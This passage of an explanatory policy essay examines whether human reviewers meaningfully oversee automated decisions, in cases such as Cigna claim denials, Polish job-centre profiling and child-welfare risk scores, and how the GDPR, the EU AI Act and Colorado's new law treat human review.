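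The documents show how fast the doctors worked, but not how many denials were wrong. In one case, Cigna wrongly refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the patient could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would have exposed few of its mistakes.

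### Overrides in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to training, subsidies and other help. The software scored the answers to 24 questions, eight from existing records and 16 that a counsellor filled in after interviewing the person. About a third of people ended up in the group with the poorest prospects, which was offered hardly any help.

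The counsellor saw the questions, a fixed list of answers to each, and the group the software recommended. She did not see the scoring formula, which the labour ministry kept secret until a court ordered its release. She could ask the person in front of her for more information but had little time. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 people in 2014. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question she had to fill in.

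Counsellors could change the recommended group, and almost half had done so at least once, but they changed it in only 0.58% of cases. Later counts were higher but still below 4%. Counsellors had to type a justification only when they changed the recommendation, and the screen then displayed a warning that the system recorded all changes. According to AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland*, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and also feared trouble from their supervisors.

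Nobody knows how many recommendations were wrong, so a detection rate can't be calculated from these figures. They also understate how often counsellors disagreed with the software, because a counsellor could change the answers instead of the result. For example, the list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for a homeless person. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the lowest group, whatever the score. In a later article, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how staff worked around the system without openly correcting it.

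A manager who looked only at the override rate would have concluded that counsellors almost always agreed with the software. These hidden changes did not necessarily help the people being profiled, who could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked or appeal against the result. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. Poland abolished it after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, had to define which personal data the system could use.

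### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a tool that gives each report of possible abuse or neglect a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely the authorities are to later remove a child from the home or receive another report. Hotline staff use the score to help decide whether to send an investigator.

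Staff saw the score with no explanation, but they had the caller's account and could open the county's records on the family. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

The county later found that a software fault had miscalculated some of the inputs, partly by returning zeros for events in a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

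| What staff saw | Share of cases they investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Staff rejected 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels, compared with 34% of all "mandatory" labels. They could spot mistakes to some extent, but they still investigated most of the mislabelled families. They did much better when the score was too low. In the 11–15 range, they were about twice as likely to investigate a family if its correct score was higher. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the other families they visited in that range, which suggests that staff had good reason to send them.

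Staff could have produced these results without realising that a score was wrong, by deciding mainly from the call and the records, which also reflected the family's true history. But they did not ignore the tool. Among cases whose correct score called for a "mandatory" label, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. The correct score is only what the model would have calculated from the right inputs, and it can still be wrong about a child.

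Staff apparently corrected many individual cases without discovering the fault that linked them. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of this success to the records, which contained correct information even when the score was wrong. Staff had also made these decisions without a score before, and people hired later may not do as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that an explanation listing the model's inputs might have helped staff discover the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

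### A trial that measured harm to children

The study of Allegheny County used decisions that staff had already made. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. They saw the tool's score for about half of the families, chosen at random, and worked as before on the rest.

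As in Allegheny, the score ran from 1 to 20 and came without an explanation. The teams had been trained not to rely on it alone and could look up nearly all the information behind it. They also heard the caller's allegation, which the model did not use. They consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, then discussed the case until everyone agreed.

Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure harm. Children whose families had a visible score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations. This effect is small for the average child and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Most of the improvement seems to have come from a few children with extremely high levels of harm, although the researchers had not planned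 that analysis.

The teams chose different families to investigate; they did not carry out more investigations overall or simply investigate more children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score summarised the family's history, so they had more time to consider the new allegation in light of it. The gains were greatest in complicated cases.

The trial is better evidence than an override rate because it measured what happened to the people affected. But it compared social workers who had an algorithm's score with social workers who didn't, so it did not directly test what human review adds to the score. The law and practical limits ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how such a group would have fared, and concluded that social workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Group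 discussion may also have helped the social workers, so the result may not carry over to a claims handler working alone.

In both counties, reviewers did fairly well without any explanation of the score. They had evidence that the model did not have or had misread. This fits Mishra and colleagues' suggestion that explanations do little to expose errors unless they add evidence about the case. Neither study tested an interface that presents such documents one at a time.

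### Can overseers stop discrimination?

A reviewer who looks at one application at a time may not notice that a system treats men and women differently. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals could prevent such discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with some of the participants and with experts.

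Participants took the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether it came from the fair system or the generic, discriminatory one. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

The 55% figure does not necessarily mean that people deferred to the AI, because with two equally likely options, someone who ignored the advice would still match it about half the time. According to an early account by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024), overseers largely ignored the advice. Overseers who ignore the advice can reject a discriminatory recommendation and still discriminate for reasons of their own. The participants' choices reflected their personal preferences about as much with the AI as without it.

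EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well because it had many participants who did this kind of work for a living, but it doesn't show that oversight can never help. An employer trying to find discrimination would do better to use paired applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

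### Why review fails, and what an interface can change

Weak reviews in these workplaces had several causes, and a better screen would help with only some of them.

| Cause | Example | What an interface can change |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 234 people for each Polish counsellor | It can cut the time spent searching, but not the number of cases |
| Missing information | Cigna's doctors saw no patient records, according to former employees | It can put the original documents beside the decision |
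| Lack of authority | Allegheny staff could not close a "mandatory" case alone | Very little, because managers decide who has the final say |
| Disagreement that costs more effort than agreement | Polish counsellors had to justify only their changes | It can make the two verdicts equally easy to record |

Workload limits how much a better arrangement of supporting items can improve review. If Cigna's doctors had needed five minutes to review each claim properly, software that halved this time would still have left them with 12,500 hours of work, instead of the 100 they spent. To make time for this, the company would have had to hire more doctors, deny fewer claims or pay the small ones without review.

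The cost of disagreeing can be put into a simple formula. Let $q$ be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the decision is wrong, $L$ the loss she attaches to a wrong verdict in either direction, and $k$ the extra effort of disagreeing. She should reject the decision only if

$$qL > (1-q)L + k, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{k}{L}\right).$$

If both verdicts take the same effort, she rejects any decision she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If $k$ is half of $L$, she rejects a decision only when she is more than 75% sure it is wrong. If $k$ is as large as $L$, she never rejects anything. A busy counsellor who has to type a justification and worries about her supervisor could easily be close to that point, even if she doubts many of the recommendations.

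Making it harder to overrule the software can be reasonable when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval only to leave a high-risk report uninvestigated, because missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit. Poland's rule applied to overrides in every direction, so it favored the software's recommendation regardless of which mistake would be worse.

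The insurer could require a written reason for acceptances too, but that would add to the workload, and handlers would soon paste in the same sentence each time. It would be less work for the handler to finish by clicking the supporting item that decided the case, whether she accepts or rejects the flag. In the opening example, she would click the renewal letter, which takes a second and gives the insurer more information than "claim approved" does.

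Authority is harder to change because it depends on how managers treat the people who disagree. An override button gives staff neither authority nor a suitable way to override the system if they are afraid to use it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, questions common assumptions about human reviewers, including that they have the authority to decide, that they have a suitable way to override the system, and that explanations improve their oversight.

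*How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, divides the influences on reviewers into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It points out that earlier research concentrated on reviewers' mental limits. The same counsellor might have overruled the software more often if they had had half as many cases and a different manager.

### What EU law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law allows them, or the person has explicitly consented. When the decision relies on contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that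 a human intervene.

Much therefore depends on what counts as human involvement. A regulator's consultation paper, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), quotes European guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer's oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. However, according to the consultation paper, nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

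In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. By that reasoning, if staff leave a system's recommendations unchanged in more than 99% of cases, the recommendations could arguably be automated decisions themselves, even if a person clicks the button to approve them.

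The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
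- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The two articles address missing information and lack of authority quite directly, but they do not set a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case. An organisation could argue that an overworked reviewer lacks the necessary support, but a regulator or court would have to decide how much support is enough.

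These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply most of them from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The insurer's fraud flags would probably fall outside the list, which covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not claims for stolen cameras.

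### Colorado's law and draft rules

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but repealed and replaced it before enforcing it. The governor signed the replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, on 14 May 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it drops the earlier law's mandatory impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care, and focuses instead on telling people about bad outcomes that an automated system influenced. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the rules by then.

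Those rules were still a draft in early October 2026, so the final version may differ. The attorney general's office published the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) on 11 August, and its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) lists a public hearing for 26 October.

The draft covers decisions that an automated system "materially influences" in fields such as employment, housing and health care. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, a business would have to tell a person who received a bad outcome what specific part the system played and the main reasons for the outcome. A general reference to "internal policies" would not be enough. The business would also have to detail the data sources, according to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm for employers. The draft also provides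 for meaningful human review and, according to Ogletree Deakins, stresses the review's independence and the authority to override the system.

In Colorado, human review happens after a bad outcome, when the person affected requests it, so it would not help the many people who never ask. Cigna's internal estimate that 5% of patients would appeal suggests that this group could be very large when the amounts are small.

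### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because human review appears to provide protection that it can't deliver. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software vendor can blame the reviewer.

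He proposes shifting responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then examine this case, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

Koulu, a legal scholar, similarly warns that human oversight in EU policy can become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting people's rights. Cigna's signatures, as former employees describe them, resemble what Green and Koulu warn about. Each letter carried a doctor's name, and the patient had no way to tell that the doctor had not opened the file.

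The main reply is that oversight can be genuine if organisations measure it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that human control needs continuous and rigorous assessment, and accepts that without such assessment it may fail to protect people or even make matters worse. If reviewers can see the evidence and the organisation knows how many errors they catch, it has more than a signature to show that a review took place. The two child-welfare studies also count against the first step of Green's argument, since staff there used their judgement and seem to have improved some decisions.

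This reply answers Green only in part. Both sides want evidence, but Green wants it before an agency adopts the system, whereas continuous assessment can begin after the system has already affected people. He is right that the evidence should come first when a mistake is hard to undo. Before the system decides any real cases, an agency could run a trial with deliberately planted errors and publish the share that reviewers caught.

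Measurement also can't determine whether a system should exist. Allegheny's staff could overrule a score, but they had no say in whether the county should predict which families will lose their children. In Poland, even perfect reviewers would have put people in a group that got almost no help. A court, auditors and campaigners ended that system, and reviewers' overrides played no part.

### Where the law would reward a record of each item

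An item-by-item interface can record which supporting items it showed, which ones the reviewer opened, what she decided and which item was decisive. Several legal duties would make such a record useful.

Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate its compliance. If it claims that a human made the decision, a record showing that the reviewer opened the renewal letter and changed the outcome is much stronger evidence than a log containing only "approved". The guidelines also require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, which is a reason to record the items she did not open as well.

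The AI Act gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Colorado's draft would require much the same after a bad outcome. An organisation that kept a record of the review could base its explanation on the evidence the reviewer used, instead of asking a language model to write a plausible reason afterwards. A customer who then asked for human review could point to the item that was wrong.

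Because Colorado emphasizes independence, the second reviewer should record her own verdict before she sees the first reviewer's verdict and chosen items.

The AI Act's rules on logs provide a weaker incentive. High-risk systems must automatically record events, and the organisations that use them must generally keep those logs for at least six months. But the Act specifies that logs must identify who verified a result only if the system recognises people remotely, for example by their faces. For most of those systems, two people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An employer could comply with the logging rules for a hiring system without keeping a useful record of what its reviewers looked at.

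A detailed record can also make reviewers worse at their jobs. The Polish system recorded every change and warned counsellors about it, which gave them a reason not to change the recommendation. If an insurer counted how many items each handler opened, handlers would learn to open items without reading them. The insurer should record acceptances in the same detail as rejections and should not use the counts to rank staff. It still needs seeded errors to find out whether handlers catch mistakes. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a detection rate that reviewers have to reach.
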